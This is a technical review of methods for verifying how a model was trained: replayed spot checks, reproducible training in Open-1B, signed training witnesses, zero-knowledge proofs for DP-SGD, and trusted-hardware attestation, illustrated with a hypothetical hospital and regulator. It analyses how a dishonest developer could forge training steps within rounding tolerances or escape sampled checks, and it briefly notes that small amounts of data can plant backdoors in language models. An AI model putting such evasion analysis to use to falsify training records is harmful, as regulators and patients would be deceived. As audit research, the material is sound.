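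The second test stops the prover from adapting its data to the weights. Before training, the prover hashes every example, combines the hashes with a random number it chooses, and hashes the result to get a seed. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data, so any change to the dataset would produce an unrelated order. The verifier can recalculate the seed from the hashes and test whether the checkpoints fit that order.

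The new tests took 1.3 percent as much compute as the training when applied to 1 percent of the examples. They could detect when a prover had skipped as little as 5 percent of the data it claimed to have used in a segment. Undeclared extra data is harder to find, because the verifier does not know which texts to test for memorisation. Replaying the training did expose such additions, but only if the verifier replayed the right segment. Choi and colleagues state that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would go undetected, so their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model. It also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist until the model generates it.

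Differential privacy would limit how much the hospital group's model can memorise about any one record, so the memorisation test may find nothing even in an honest run. Choi and colleagues leave open whether the test works on models trained with differential privacy.

Their method also requires the group to trust the verifier with its data, weights and code. Replaying only a few steps does not help much. Suppose the group trained for 20,000 steps, each record had a 1 percent chance of entering each batch, and the regulator replays 200 steps. The chance that a given patient's record is in none of those 200 batches is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13 percent, so the regulator would see about 87 percent of the records. It would also need the random seeds, and anyone who has those can calculate the noise and subtract it, so the training record of a private run is as sensitive as the patients' files.

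### How much a spot check catches

Suppose that the verifier replays each step with probability q and that a replay always exposes a false step. A record with k false steps passes only if the verifier happens to pick none of them, which has a probability of (1 − q)^k. The chance of catching the prover is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^k

| False steps in the record | Replaying 0.1% of steps | Replaying 1% of steps | Replaying 10% of steps |
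|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99.997% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99.996% | Almost 100% |

Spot checks therefore work well against a developer who cheats throughout the run. If the hospital group had used half the declared noise in all 20,000 steps to get a more accurate model, replaying even 0.1 percent of them would almost certainly reveal it. But if only one step were false, the verifier would have to replay 95 percent of the run to have a 95 percent chance of catching it.

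A few false steps can matter a great deal. One step without noise would invalidate the group's proof that ε = 2. A patient who withdrew consent has reason to object if the group used her record even once. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a small number of examples can plant a backdoor in a language model. A typical training step for the paper's own model processed 1,152 sequences of text, so a single step could include many such examples.

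The formula assumes that the prover commits to the whole record before it learns which steps the verifier will replay. It also assumes that the prover cannot submit another record if the first one fails.

If the record has only occasional checkpoints, the verifier has to replay whole segments, and its chance of catching false steps depends on how many segments contain them. The GPT-2 run of Choi and colleagues had 18 segments of 1,000 steps each. Replaying one segment takes 5.6 percent of the original computation, but if all the false steps are in one segment, a verifier that picks a segment at random will miss them 17 times out of 18. Spreading the same computation over many short segments would give the verifier a better chance of catching false steps scattered through the run, but the prover would have to store many more checkpoints.

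### Why honest replays differ

Replaying a training step reliably exposes a false record only if replaying a correctly recorded step gives the same result every time. It usually doesn't, because computers round after each operation, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions.

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the order of addition changes the result. It uses a common 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. But if the computer first adds −65,504 and 1, the exact answer is −65,503, which the format cannot represent. The computer rounds it to −65,504, and adding 65,504 then gives 0.

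Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most training, split long sums into parts and add them in parallel. Different GPU models combine the parts in different ways. In another example from Badash and colleagues, the same short calculation gives 0 on one NVIDIA chip and 0.002 on another.

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish deterministic computations, which give the same result each time on the same machine, from reproducible ones, which give bit-for-bit identical results on different machines. The standard settings in training software provide only determinism, but an outside verifier usually has different hardware and so needs reproducibility.

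Researchers have tried three remedies. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) has the trainer round intermediate results so that small errors disappear before they accumulate. Two machines may still round differently if a number lies close to the boundary between two rounded values, so the trainer records its rounding decisions and the auditor follows them. Badash and colleagues point out that storing these decisions takes a lot of space.

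Badash and colleagues leave the training as it is and make the verifier's computer imitate the developer's chip. NVIDIA does not fully document how its chips multiply matrices, the operation that makes up most of training, so they fed the chips chosen numbers and inferred the order of additions, the internal precision and the rounding rule from the results. One generation of chips, for example, adds 16 products in two stages, while a later one adds them all at once and keeps one more bit of precision.

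Badash and colleagues then wrote programs that follow the same rules on an ordinary processor. The programs' results matched the chips' exactly in 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices. The method does not slow the developer's training, and the verifier only needs to know which type of GPU the developer used. The verifier's computation is slow, but it has to run only once. So far, Hawkeye reproduces only matrix multiplication, and only for three generations of NVIDIA chips. Badash and colleagues leave complete training runs and other operations, such as the attention mechanism in language models, to future work.

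The remaining option is to change the training software so that every machine does the same arithmetic in the same order. This makes training much slower, but a developer has now used it to train an entire language model.

### Open-1B

The company Gensyn released Open-1B in September 2026. The model has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens of text in 80,957 steps, which took 48 GPUs about a month. Gensyn published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a full checkpoint every 100 steps. It also released a program that lets anyone replay a step on a consumer GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer. The hash of the result must match the published hash exactly, so the verifier doesn't need to set a tolerance for numerical differences.

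To make this possible, Donaghy and colleagues had to remove every source of variation between machines:

- Their software adds numbers in one fixed order on all hardware.
- Some chips multiply and add in a single operation that rounds once, while others round after each part. The software always does the two separately.
- Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so the software does the same everywhere.
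- Each random number depends only on the seed and on its position in the sequence, so it does not matter how many processors share the work.
- The order of the training text does not depend on the number of GPUs either. A single machine can go through the work of all 48 in turn and combine their gradients in the same order as the original cluster.

Exact arithmetic slows training. In tests without hashing, ordinary PyTorch processed 6.8 times as many tokens per second on one machine with eight GPUs, and 5.2 times as many on six machines. The real run also computed a hash at every step, which took about six of a typical step's 28 seconds. Counting the time spent hashing, ordinary PyTorch was about 6.7 times as fast on six machines. Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate most of that time by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

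These figures depend on Gensyn's decision to do most of the arithmetic with 8-bit whole numbers. With the usual 16-bit numbers, the reproducible software was 12 times slower than PyTorch on one machine. The 8-bit arithmetic made Open-1B somewhat worse at predicting text than a conventional version of the same model. Because training was so slow, Gensyn also trained Open-1B on only a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

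The run's final hash commits Gensyn to one account of the training, but it becomes evidence that the account is true only when somebody replays the steps. Donaghy and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the hash "definitively proves that the model was trained exactly as declared." Gensyn did compare hashes when it restarted the run after technical failures and repeated some steps, but that was an internal check.

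For outside checks, Gensyn relies on many volunteers who each replay a small part of the run. Judging by the published speeds, one step should take about 15 minutes on a single GPU of the type used in the original run, and longer on consumer hardware. The entire run would take about two and a half years on that same GPU. Saving the full state after every step would have required roughly 1.3 million gigabytes of storage, so an auditor checking a step between two published checkpoints presumably has to replay all the steps since the earlier one.

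The volunteers also need some coordination. If they replayed 80,957 steps chosen at random, they would repeat many and miss about 37 percent of the run. Covering every step this way would take about 960,000 replays on average. Donaghy and colleagues do not report how many steps outsiders have replayed, and no public count seems to exist, so nobody can say how much of Open-1B outsiders have verified.

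Anyone who relies on the volunteers' reports has to trust the volunteers to some extent. Others can confirm a reported mismatch by replaying the same step, but a false report of a match might go unnoticed. To check Gensyn's run, auditors also depend on Gensyn's own arithmetic library, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary.

Requiring the replay to match exactly avoids one of the weaknesses that undermined proof-of-learning, and checking every segment would avoid the problem of choosing which ones to check. But the method works because everything about Open-1B is public, including the random seed. The hospital group cannot publish its patients' records or the seed for its noise.

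### Training Witnesses

The system that Liu and Sharma presented in September 2026 keeps the data with the developer. A protected program runs alongside the training on the developer's machines, records every step, replays a random sample and signs the results. The outsider checks only this signed record, and checking it takes little memory and a single processor core.

At every step, the program saves a hash of the batch, a fingerprint of any values the update rule carries over from earlier steps, and a "sketch" of the weights before and after the update. To make a sketch, it multiplies each matrix of weights by a fixed, narrower matrix to get a much smaller one, then hashes the result. This is fast enough to do at every step, unlike saving all the weights. A sketch contains less information than the weights, so some changes to the weights would leave it the same. Liu and Sharma prove that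 such changes cannot be confined to a few weights, which makes them easier to detect in other ways. They also tried to alter a finished model's behaviour without changing its sketch, but every attempt changed it.

The program records the state before and after each step, then uses a hash of that record and secret values to decide whether to replay the step. The developer therefore cannot know in advance which steps are safe to falsify. In the experiments, the program replayed 1 percent of steps. Each replay uses the same machine and compiled code as the original step, so differences between chips do not matter. The verifier accepts one attempt per registered run and counts an abandoned run as a failure, so a developer cannot keep retrying until no false step is replayed.

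Outsiders can also use the record to check whether a particular text was in the training data. For every batch, the program stores a short hash of each fixed-length sequence of tokens. Someone who has the text can calculate the same hashes and look for them in the record. A match shows that the run used the text, and if the record is complete, the absence of a match shows that it did not. Only exact copies match, so the check would miss a paraphrase or a text with different spelling.

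This feature would create a conflict for the hospital group. A patient who withdrew consent would want proof that the group left out her record. But if anyone with a copy of a record can find out for certain whether the group used it, the insurer can too, which differential privacy is supposed to prevent. The group would have to restrict who may ask about which records, or give up one of the two assurances.

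The method adds little overhead compared with Open-1B's. In tests with a 2.02-billion-parameter model on two GPUs, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. These tests were short, covering about 100 million tokens, whereas Open-1B's full run used 4,000 times as many. The program can also do some of its copying while the GPUs wait for data from each other, which limits the slowdown.

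Liu and Sharma tested detection on a model with 100 million parameters by adding, removing or replacing training text. They report near-certain detection when the amount of altered text matched what earlier research found sufficient to corrupt a model. But the changes were spread evenly over the run, which made many steps false. If a developer altered only one step, spot checks would still miss it 99 times out of 100.

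All of this depends on the protected program. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer controls the training code, data, memory and storage, but cannot alter the program, imitate it or extract its code. In the version they tested, the only protection is that the program's code is deliberately hard to understand. They describe this as an engineering assumption, and their proof that false records rarely pass relies on it. A developer who bypassed the protection could sign a record of training that never happened, and the share of steps replayed would not matter.

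The design also works with protections other than disguising the program. The program could run inside trusted hardware, or it could produce a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. Liu and Sharma use the cryptographic proof in their mathematical argument, but they chose the disguised program because it is faster. The figure of 1.19 therefore applies only to the disguised program, which offers weaker protection.

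## What do zero-knowledge proofs about training establish, and what do they cost?

A zero-knowledge proof would let the hospital group show the regulator that it ran DP-SGD as declared, without revealing its records, weights or random seeds. The proof covers every step of the run, so a single false step makes it fail, and it does not rely on a protected program on the group's own machines. However, in experiments with simple models, generating the proof took hundreds or thousands of times as long as training.

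### The statement

The prover publishes the training algorithm T and commitments to its dataset and weights. It then proves that it knows a dataset D and weights M that match the commitments, and random numbers J, such that T(D, J) = M. Policharla and coauthors stated this in essentially the same form in 2023. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the proof for an adapted language model fails, except with negligible probability, if the developer used a text that the agreed policy forbids, skipped or reordered updates, or changed a setting.

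T stays public because the verifier needs it to check the proof. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the training procedure is often a trade secret, so some developers may object. The hospital group has less reason to object, since the regulator needs the sampling rate, the noise level and the number of steps anyway to calculate ε. The proof does not establish whether the committed records are genuine.

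### From a gradient step to equations

Most proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime q, so counting returns to 0 after q − 1. They handle only addition and multiplication directly, and build every other operation from those two.

Logistic regression, the model that Policharla and coauthors chose, is about the simplest case. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability. One training step is

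w_new = w_old − (a/B) · Xᵀ(f(X · w_old) − y)

where X contains the B records of a batch, y their correct labels, a the learning rate, and f the function that produces the probability. Apart from f, this consists of additions and multiplications. For a record with two inputs, the prover can write p₁ = x₁w₁, p₂ = x₂w₂ and s = p₁ + p₂, and continue like this until it reaches the new weights. It then has to prove that hidden numbers exist which satisfy all these equations.

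Many systems avoid checking the equations one at a time by packing the numbers into polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, so if the prover's polynomial is wrong, a check at a random point misses the error with probability at most d/q. With d = 1,000 and a 128-bit prime q, this probability is less than one in 10³⁵.

Rounding is harder. Training uses fractions, so the prover scales them up to whole numbers. With a scale of 1,000, for example, 0.123 becomes 123 and 0.456 becomes 456. Adding them causes no trouble, but their product is 56,088, and the prover has to cut it back to 56 before the next operation. The equation

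56,088 = 1,000 × 56 + 88

shows this only if the remainder lies between 0 and 999, since otherwise other quotients would satisfy it too. Numbers modulo a prime have no natural order, so the prover typically splits the remainder into binary digits and proves for each digit b that b(b − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1. A 16-digit remainder thus adds at least 16 equations to a single multiplication.

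The function f raises the same problem because it contains an exponential. Policharla and coauthors replace it with three straight pieces: 0 below −1/2, x + 1/2 from −1/2 to 1/2, and 1 above 1/2. At x = 0.4, f gives 0.60 and the replacement gives 0.90. This is a large difference, but they cite earlier work in which such changes hardly affected accuracy. Newer systems often use lookups, in which the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. Even so, *zkLLMPoT* reports that 56 to 64 percent of the proving time went to one nonlinear function, the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities.

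Replacing f does not weaken a differential privacy guarantee. The privacy theorem holds for whatever vectors the algorithm clips, so a cruder f may produce a worse model but cannot raise ε. Rounding the noise, however, can weaken the guarantee, as the audit of Apple's software showed.

To reduce the computation needed for rounding, Policharla and coauthors have the prover simulate a group of parties, for instance 128, who compute together, each holding a share of every number that is meaningless on its own. The parties can round a hidden number by adding a random mask, revealing the sum and publicly cutting off its last digits. The prover commits to what each simulated party saw, and the verifier inspects a few of them at random. Used alone, this technique produces proofs as large as the computation, so the protocol combines it with a more compact kind of proof for the additions and multiplications.

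The test used 262,144 records with 1,024 inputs each. Ordinary training took about one second, while producing the proof took about 70 minutes. An hour of that was spent on data checks that the prover could reuse for another model. These timings exclude a separate preparatory phase. The verifier needed about 27 seconds, and the whole proof was smaller than 350 megabytes. An earlier general-purpose system, running an even simpler model on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory, ran out of memory at 2,000 records.

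### Joining the steps

Training a neural network takes thousands of steps, and a regulator doesn't want a separate proof for each one. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that solves this problem. After each step, the prover commits to the new weights and proves both that the step was correct and that a valid proof exists for all the steps before it. The last proof therefore covers the entire run, and its size and the time needed to check it don't depend on how long the training lasts.

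Kaizen generated proofs of training for VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters, using batches of 16. Proving each step took 22 minutes in the first version and about 15 in the published one. Verification takes about a tenth of a second. At the published version's proving speed, a single pass through the hospital group's 100,000 records would take 6,250 steps and about 64 days, not including any clipping or noise.

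Other systems are faster per step. Sun, Bai and colleagues report in *zkDL* that proving each batch update takes less than a second, though differences in networks and hardware make such figures hard to compare. For large language models, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls fine-tuning the natural starting point, because efficient methods change only a small set of weights added to the large base model. VeriLoRA, a system for proving this kind of fine-tuning, needs about 250 seconds per step for a model with 13 billion parameters, according to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. A thousand steps would take almost three days, which a developer might accept for a valuable model. But the proof would not cover pretraining, which uses most of the data.

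Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also quote an estimate that proving an entire large training run with existing methods would multiply the computation required by about 500,000. A run that took one day would then need nearly 1,400 years on the same machines. They propose proving only a random sample instead. The developer would hash intermediate results throughout the run, and a device controlled by the auditor would record the traffic between machines. When challenged on a step, the developer would repeat it and prove that randomly chosen entries were correct.

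The paper estimates that this would add about 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, excluding the proofs themselves, and that a working prototype is three years away. Both figures are projections, and the paper lists 13 open problems. Sampling also brings back the weakness of replay, because it will probably miss false steps if a long run contains only a few.

### Proofs over approximate arithmetic

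Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also aim to prove the arithmetic that the chips actually performed. Existing systems prove a whole-number version of training, which rounds differently. A developer can avoid the mismatch by releasing the weights that the whole-number version produced, but such a proof does not certify an ordinary run on graphics processors.

Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, published in November, take a different approach to rounding. Their proof concerns the exact result C(x), meaning what the computation would give with no rounding at all, and both prover and verifier may calculate approximately. It has two thresholds, Δ₀ and a larger Δ:

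- If the claimed result y is within Δ₀ of C(x), the verifier always accepts an honest proof.
- If y is more than Δ away, the verifier rejects with high probability, whatever the prover does.

Between the two thresholds there is no promise either way.

Checks at random points work less well with approximate numbers. Modulo a prime, a wrong polynomial almost never gives exactly the right value at a random point, but with approximate numbers it only has to come close, so a dishonest prover could try to shrink its error a little in every round until it fell within the tolerance. Das and colleagues prevent this by taking all the points from the unit circle in the complex plane, where they can bound how often a polynomial is small. They also set the tolerances by working backwards from the final check, so that a large error at the output almost certainly stays above the tolerance at every later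 stage. An earlier paper from 2026 did this for one component of such proofs, and Das and colleagues extend it to whole computations made of additions and multiplications.

For training, this changes what a proof could establish, but not yet the computing resources needed to produce it. The paper contains theorems but no benchmarks. The number of extra digits its theorem specifies grows roughly in proportion to the depth of the computation, and a 10,000-step run is at least 10,000 layers deep. That many digits are sufficient but may not be necessary.

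A more basic problem is that closeness to the exact result may be the wrong test for a long run. Jia and colleagues found that repeating a run from the same starting point gave weights almost as far from the original as an unrelated model's. An honest developer's final weights may therefore be far from C(x). The method looks better suited to single steps, where rounding errors are still tiny, but a verifier who accepts a small tolerance at every step must again ask how much a dishonest prover could do within it.

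### Proving that training was private

None of these systems handles the clipping or noise used in DP-SGD. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) presents the first zero-knowledge proof for DP-SGD. The prover, a hospital in one of the paper's examples, first agrees with the verifier on the algorithm and its settings. The prover then commits to its data, and the proof covers each step of the algorithm.

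Clipping becomes part of the equations. For every example in a batch, the proof shows that the group computed the gradient g correctly and then replaced it with

g × min(1, C/‖g‖)

where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length and C is the clipping limit. The regulator sees none of the gradients. It learns only that the equations hold for every example, so no record had more influence than the privacy calculation assumes.

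The noise needs more care. The group could favour small noise if it picked the random seed, and the regulator could subtract the noise if it knew the seed, so they produce the seed together:

1. The group picks a random string k and sends the regulator a commitment to it.
2. The regulator picks its own random string r, signs it together with the commitment, and sends both r and the signature to the group.
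3. The group combines the strings bit by bit into the seed s, with a 1 wherever k and r differ. If k is 1011 and r is 0110, s is 1101.

The group cannot control the seed s because it fixed k before it saw r, and the regulator doesn't know s because it never sees k. If either k or r is random, so is s. The group then proves that all its random choices came from s, including the noise. A standard formula makes the noise by turning pairs of evenly distributed random numbers into pairs from a bell curve.

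Shamsabadi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. In about 100 hours they trained and certified a model with 91 percent accuracy at ε = 0.55 and δ = 10⁻⁵. After 4 hours they had 80 percent accuracy at ε = 0.18. These results are better than a full neural network would give, because the private training covered only a logistic regression. A network trained on public images had already turned each photograph into 4,096 numbers, and the proof did not cover that network.

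Nearly all the time went into gradients. Each one took about 1.5 seconds to compute, clip and prove, so a batch of 1,024 took 25 minutes and 225 steps took about 94 hours. Adding noise took less than 5 seconds per step. If the hospital group trained the same kind of model for 10,000 steps with batches of 1,000, the proof would take about 170 days.

The certified ε is flawed because the software shuffled the records, while the accounting method assumed Poisson sampling. Better cryptography would not fix this mismatch. Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge it and say that supporting Poisson sampling would add almost no overhead.

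The regulator also gets no document it can pass on. The commitments work only for a verifier who holds a certain secret key, and that verifier has to stay online for the whole computation. A patient would have to either take the regulator's word or spend 100 hours repeating the exercise with the group.

### Checking a private solution instead of the search for it

Proving every gradient wastes computation if only the final weights matter. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) proves only that a model is close to the mathematically best one for the committed data. The main reason for this approach was that a prover who picks the random seed can bias a model even while following the correct algorithm. The seed has little influence if every acceptable model has to be close to the same optimum.

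Bell, Thudi and colleagues apply a similar idea to differential privacy. Their algorithm works through the data in phases, each with half as many records as the one before. The hospital group would have 17 phases, starting with 50,000 records, then 25,000 and so on. In each phase, the group looks for weights that minimise the average error on that phase's records plus a penalty for moving away from the previous result. It then adds noise.

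The regulator checks that the gradient at the group's solution is very short and that the noise came from a joint procedure like the one above, but not how the group found the solution. Each record belongs to one phase, so the proof covers 100,000 gradients in total, however long the search took. The fastest known training algorithms with comparable guarantees would need around 30 million gradients, ignoring constant factors.

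A short gradient is enough because the function is convex and the penalty makes it curve upwards everywhere at a rate of at least some λ. A gradient of length g can then occur only within a distance g/λ of the lowest point. For w², where λ is 2, a slope of 0.02 means that w is 0.01 from the minimum. Adding or removing one patient's record also moves the lowest point by only a limited amount, so the solutions with and without her record lie within a known distance of each other, and the group adds enough noise to hide that distance. Even if the group broke the rules and used other phases' records in its search, every solution that passes the check would be close enough for the noise to hide the difference.

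Neural networks lack this property because their error functions have many valleys and flat stretches. A small gradient doesn't reveal which valley the weights are in, and a single training record might move them to a different one. No known amount of noise would then be enough to hide that record's effect. The method could certify the last layer of a network trained on top of public features, which is also how Shamsabadi and colleagues used logistic regression.

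The paper also defines what a certificate must achieve. If both sides are honest, the procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private and the verifier never stops it. If only the prover is honest, privacy still holds against a verifier with unlimited computing power. If the prover cheats, the guarantee weakens to (ε, δ + Kp)-differential privacy, where K is a constant and p is the probability that the verifier stops the run. A prover whose cheating badly breaks privacy therefore runs a proportionally high risk of being caught.

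On a dataset the size of MNIST, with 60,000 images of 784 pixels, verification took about 3 hours on a laptop. Bell, Thudi and colleagues compare this with the 100 hours that *Confidential-DPproof* took. The new method accounts for part of the improvement, because it reduced the number of gradients by a factor of 3.8, from 225,280 to 60,000. Much of the rest must come from different hardware and software and from the smaller model, which had 784 inputs instead of 3,969 and only distinguished zeros from other digits.

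"Cheaper than training" refers to the number of gradients, and a gradient inside a proof takes far longer than an ordinary one. Training the model took less than 20 seconds on a graphics processor. The work of verification still grows in proportion to the number of records, and the paper describes it as probably impractical for very large datasets. In theory, a trusted public source of randomness would let anyone check the proof afterwards, but the tested software does not support this. The certificate also does not cover the search for good settings, and Bell, Thudi and colleagues list how to verify that search efficiently as an open question.

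### Proving a score instead of a history

*zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, describes a proof of a model's test score that leaves out training. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as how well a language model predicts medical text, and a range of acceptable scores. The auditor reveals the test texts only after the developer commits to the weights, so that nobody can tune the model to them. The developer then proves that the committed weights get the claimed score. The proof covers one pass through the model, with no gradients or updates, and takes the same amount of computation whether training took a day or a year.

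For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for a text of 512 tokens, and 131 seconds at 13 billion parameters. Verification took less than half a second. These times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations on artificial numbers, not timings of a complete proof. They exclude the commitment to the weights, which takes about two to three and a half minutes once per model. They also exclude the commitments to intermediate results, which each audit needs. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of texts, a test with a thousand of them would take around 14 hours on the smaller models. The proof also applies to a copy of the model with weights rounded to whole numbers, so the auditor still has to establish how that copy relates to the model in use.

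| System | What the proof covers | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policharla and coauthors | Whole run | Logistic regression, 1,024 inputs | 70 minutes |
| Kaizen | Whole run | Image network, 10 million parameters | 15 minutes per step |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | Language model, 13 billion parameters | 250 seconds per step |
| Confidential-DPproof | Whole private run | Logistic regression on public features | 100 hours |
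| Bell, Thudi and colleagues | Private solution | Logistic regression, 784 inputs | 3 hours |
| zkLLMPoT | Score of a finished model | Language model, 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds |

The last row of the table concerns proof of a model's score, which is a different kind of claim from those in the other rows. *zkLLMPoT* nevertheless presents its speed as an advance over Kaizen and *Confidential-DPproof*. A verifier who accepts a score gets no evidence of how the developer obtained the weights. The hospital group could prove an excellent score for a model that it trained without any noise, so no score can establish ε = 2.

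The paper suggests using the model's loss on a single text as a sign of memorisation. A patient could ask for the loss on her own record, and an unusually low value would be a reason to suspect that the group had used it. An ordinary loss would not show that the group hadn't used the record, and neither would passing a privacy audit.

For some purposes, the score is still better evidence. If the regulator wants to know whether the model finds at least 90 percent of tumours, it can check this with a proof of the model's score on scans the regulator chose, but not with even a perfect proof that DP-SGD ran for 10,000 steps. A developer can also prove a score for a model it finished years ago, whereas proving that training was private with jointly chosen noise requires the hospital group and the regulator to start before the first training step.

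## What does trusted hardware add, and whom must the verifier then trust?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can produce evidence about training by signing a statement of which program it ran. This takes a small fraction of the computation a zero-knowledge proof needs, but the hospital group's regulator has to trust the processor, the company that made it and anyone who can physically reach it.

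### Remote attestation, step by step

*Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that the chip creates a temporary key each time a TEE starts, uses it to encrypt everything the TEE keeps in memory, and destroys it when the TEE stops. No software can read the key, so even the company that runs the server sees only encrypted data.

Remote attestation then tells a distant verifier what is running inside:

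1. Measure. The hardware computes a hash of each layer of software, from the firmware (the lowest layer) through the operating system to the application. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* recommends measuring each layer before it runs, which prevents a malicious layer from keeping itself out of the record.

2. Sign. The chip signs the hashes with a private key, and a chain of certificates shows that the manufacturer vouches for this key. Neither the owner of the server nor the author of the program should be able to forge the signature. The signed report can also include a random number from the verifier, which proves that the report is new, and a hash of the finished weights.

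3. Compare. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the published code. For this, the build must be reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same file.

Aguirre and Millet demonstrated part of this in 2024 with a simpler chip that most servers already have, the trusted platform module, which measures software but does not isolate it. Their system tied the code and data of a fine-tuning run to the resulting weights. It handled only public data, and no third party had audited it.

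### What a matching measurement leaves open

A matching measurement shows which program ran, but not whether it is correct. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation alone cannot rule out vulnerabilities or backdoors. If Stevens, Ngong and colleagues had run their code in a TEE, the attestation would have been valid even though the noise was 4,096 times too small.

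*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) describes a similar gap in Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing users' AI requests on attested servers. Apple publishes the programs, but without reproducible builds outsiders have only limited ways to match them to source code. Even a perfect match would not prove that Apple learns nothing from users' data. As a hypothetical example, an approved program that reads the data to answer a request could also calculate a training update from them. To rule this out, a reviewer would have to examine the code, the settings, the model's weights, and what the system stores and sends elsewhere.

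The measurement doesn't authenticate the data either. If the hospital group loaded 100,000 invented records into the TEE, the attestation would be just as valid.

### A TEE that supervises untrusted GPUs

The simplest way to certify DP-SGD, the standard private training algorithm, would be to run all of it inside a TEE, but most TEEs are on CPUs, which train slowly. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, by Li Ge, Wenjie Qu and colleagues, only the most recent platforms, such as NVIDIA's Blackwell, fully support protected training on GPUs. Encrypted data transfers greatly slow the previous generation, and older GPUs have no TEE.

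Ge, Qu and colleagues therefore keep the noise and the official copy of the weights in a CPU's TEE and leave the heavy computation to unprotected GPUs. Each training step works as follows:

1. The GPU computes and clips the gradient of every record in the batch, then commits to the average and sends it to the TEE.
2. The TEE stops the run if the average is longer than the clipping limit C, apart from a tiny allowance for rounding. An honest average cannot be longer.
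3. With a probability of, say, 10 percent, the TEE selects the step for checking and recomputes the average from the same records. It makes this random choice only after the GPU's answer arrives.
4. The TEE adds the noise and updates the weights. It then sends the GPU the random seed for the noise, so that the GPU can make the same update.

The checks run in the background while training continues, and the TEE issues a certificate only after all of them have passed.

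Ge, Qu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning language models with at most a few hundred million parameters on one GPU. Training took 4.4 to 14.9 percent longer than ordinary private training when 10 percent of steps were checked, and 11.7 to 30.2 percent longer when 15 percent were checked. From timing five steps, they estimated that running everything inside the TEE would have taken 8.0 to 9.2 times as long. For an image classifier, each check took about 20 times as long, so they checked only 2 or 5 percent of steps, which made training 13.0 and 30.6 percent longer, respectively.

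### A budget for rounding differences

As with replay on different machines, rounding makes the GPU's results differ from the TEE's even when the developer is honest. Most of these differences are tiny, but a few are more than ten times larger, so any single tolerance loose enough to accept honest runs would also leave considerable room for cheating.

The TEE therefore keeps a running account of the differences it finds. For RoBERTa, one of the language models, the rules are:

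| Difference found in a check | What the TEE does | When it stops the run |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.16% of C | Adds the difference to a running total | The total exceeds 8.8% of C |
| More than 0.16% of C | Recomputes the step with higher precision and compares again | The new difference exceeds 1.2% of C, or more than 25 steps have needed this treatment |

Because the developer doesn't know which steps the TEE will check, these limits also restrict what can go undetected on the unchecked steps. For RoBERTa, the chance that a run passes with tolerated differences totaling more than 5.48 times C is at most 5 percent. For GPT-2, the corresponding total is 9.50 times C. In experiments, differences totaling C affected the model about as much as one completely forged step. The tolerance therefore lets a dishonest developer affect the model about as much as five to ten forged steps would, in runs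 of 5,630 to 15,330 steps.

### Which parts are proved

The 5 percent limit and the probability of catching larger deviations both have mathematical proofs, which assume that the TEE is secure and that its random choices stay hidden. The probability follows the usual spot-check formula. Checking 10 percent of steps has a 99.5 percent chance of catching a developer who forges 50 steps, but only a 10 percent chance of catching one who forges a single step.

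Even one missed step could do a lot of damage. Ge, Qu and colleagues calculate that if a developer forges M of T steps in training on N records, then in the worst case ε grows by a factor of about

√(1 + (M/T)(4N² − 1))

For the hospital group, with 100,000 records, 10,000 steps and one forged step, the factor is 2,000, so the stated ε = 2 would become about 4,000, which gives no protection. The certificate therefore cannot rule out that the group deliberately exposed a particular patient's record.

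Ge, Qu and colleagues respond that a developer who cheats usually wants a more accurate model, and that a few forged steps hardly improve accuracy. This part of the assurance rests on experiments. They tried three ways of forging steps to improve a model. With 50 forged steps, performance rose by less than one point on every task but one, where it rose by about 2.3 points. Two tests of whether outsiders could recognise training records found no measurable extra leakage. But those tests used a shopping dataset and an image dataset, not the language models, and the forged steps were designed to raise accuracy rather than leak data.

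The result also depends on the setting. Forging 120 of 5,000 steps for the image classifier at ε = 8 raised its accuracy from 72 to 85 percent. If the TEE checked 2 percent of steps, it would have about a 9 percent chance of missing all 120 forged steps. If only 50 steps were forged, the chance of missing them all would be 36 percent.

The evidence that honest runs will pass is also mostly experimental. After fixing the thresholds, Ge, Qu and colleagues tested them on only one new run. It passed easily, but a different type of GPU would need new thresholds.

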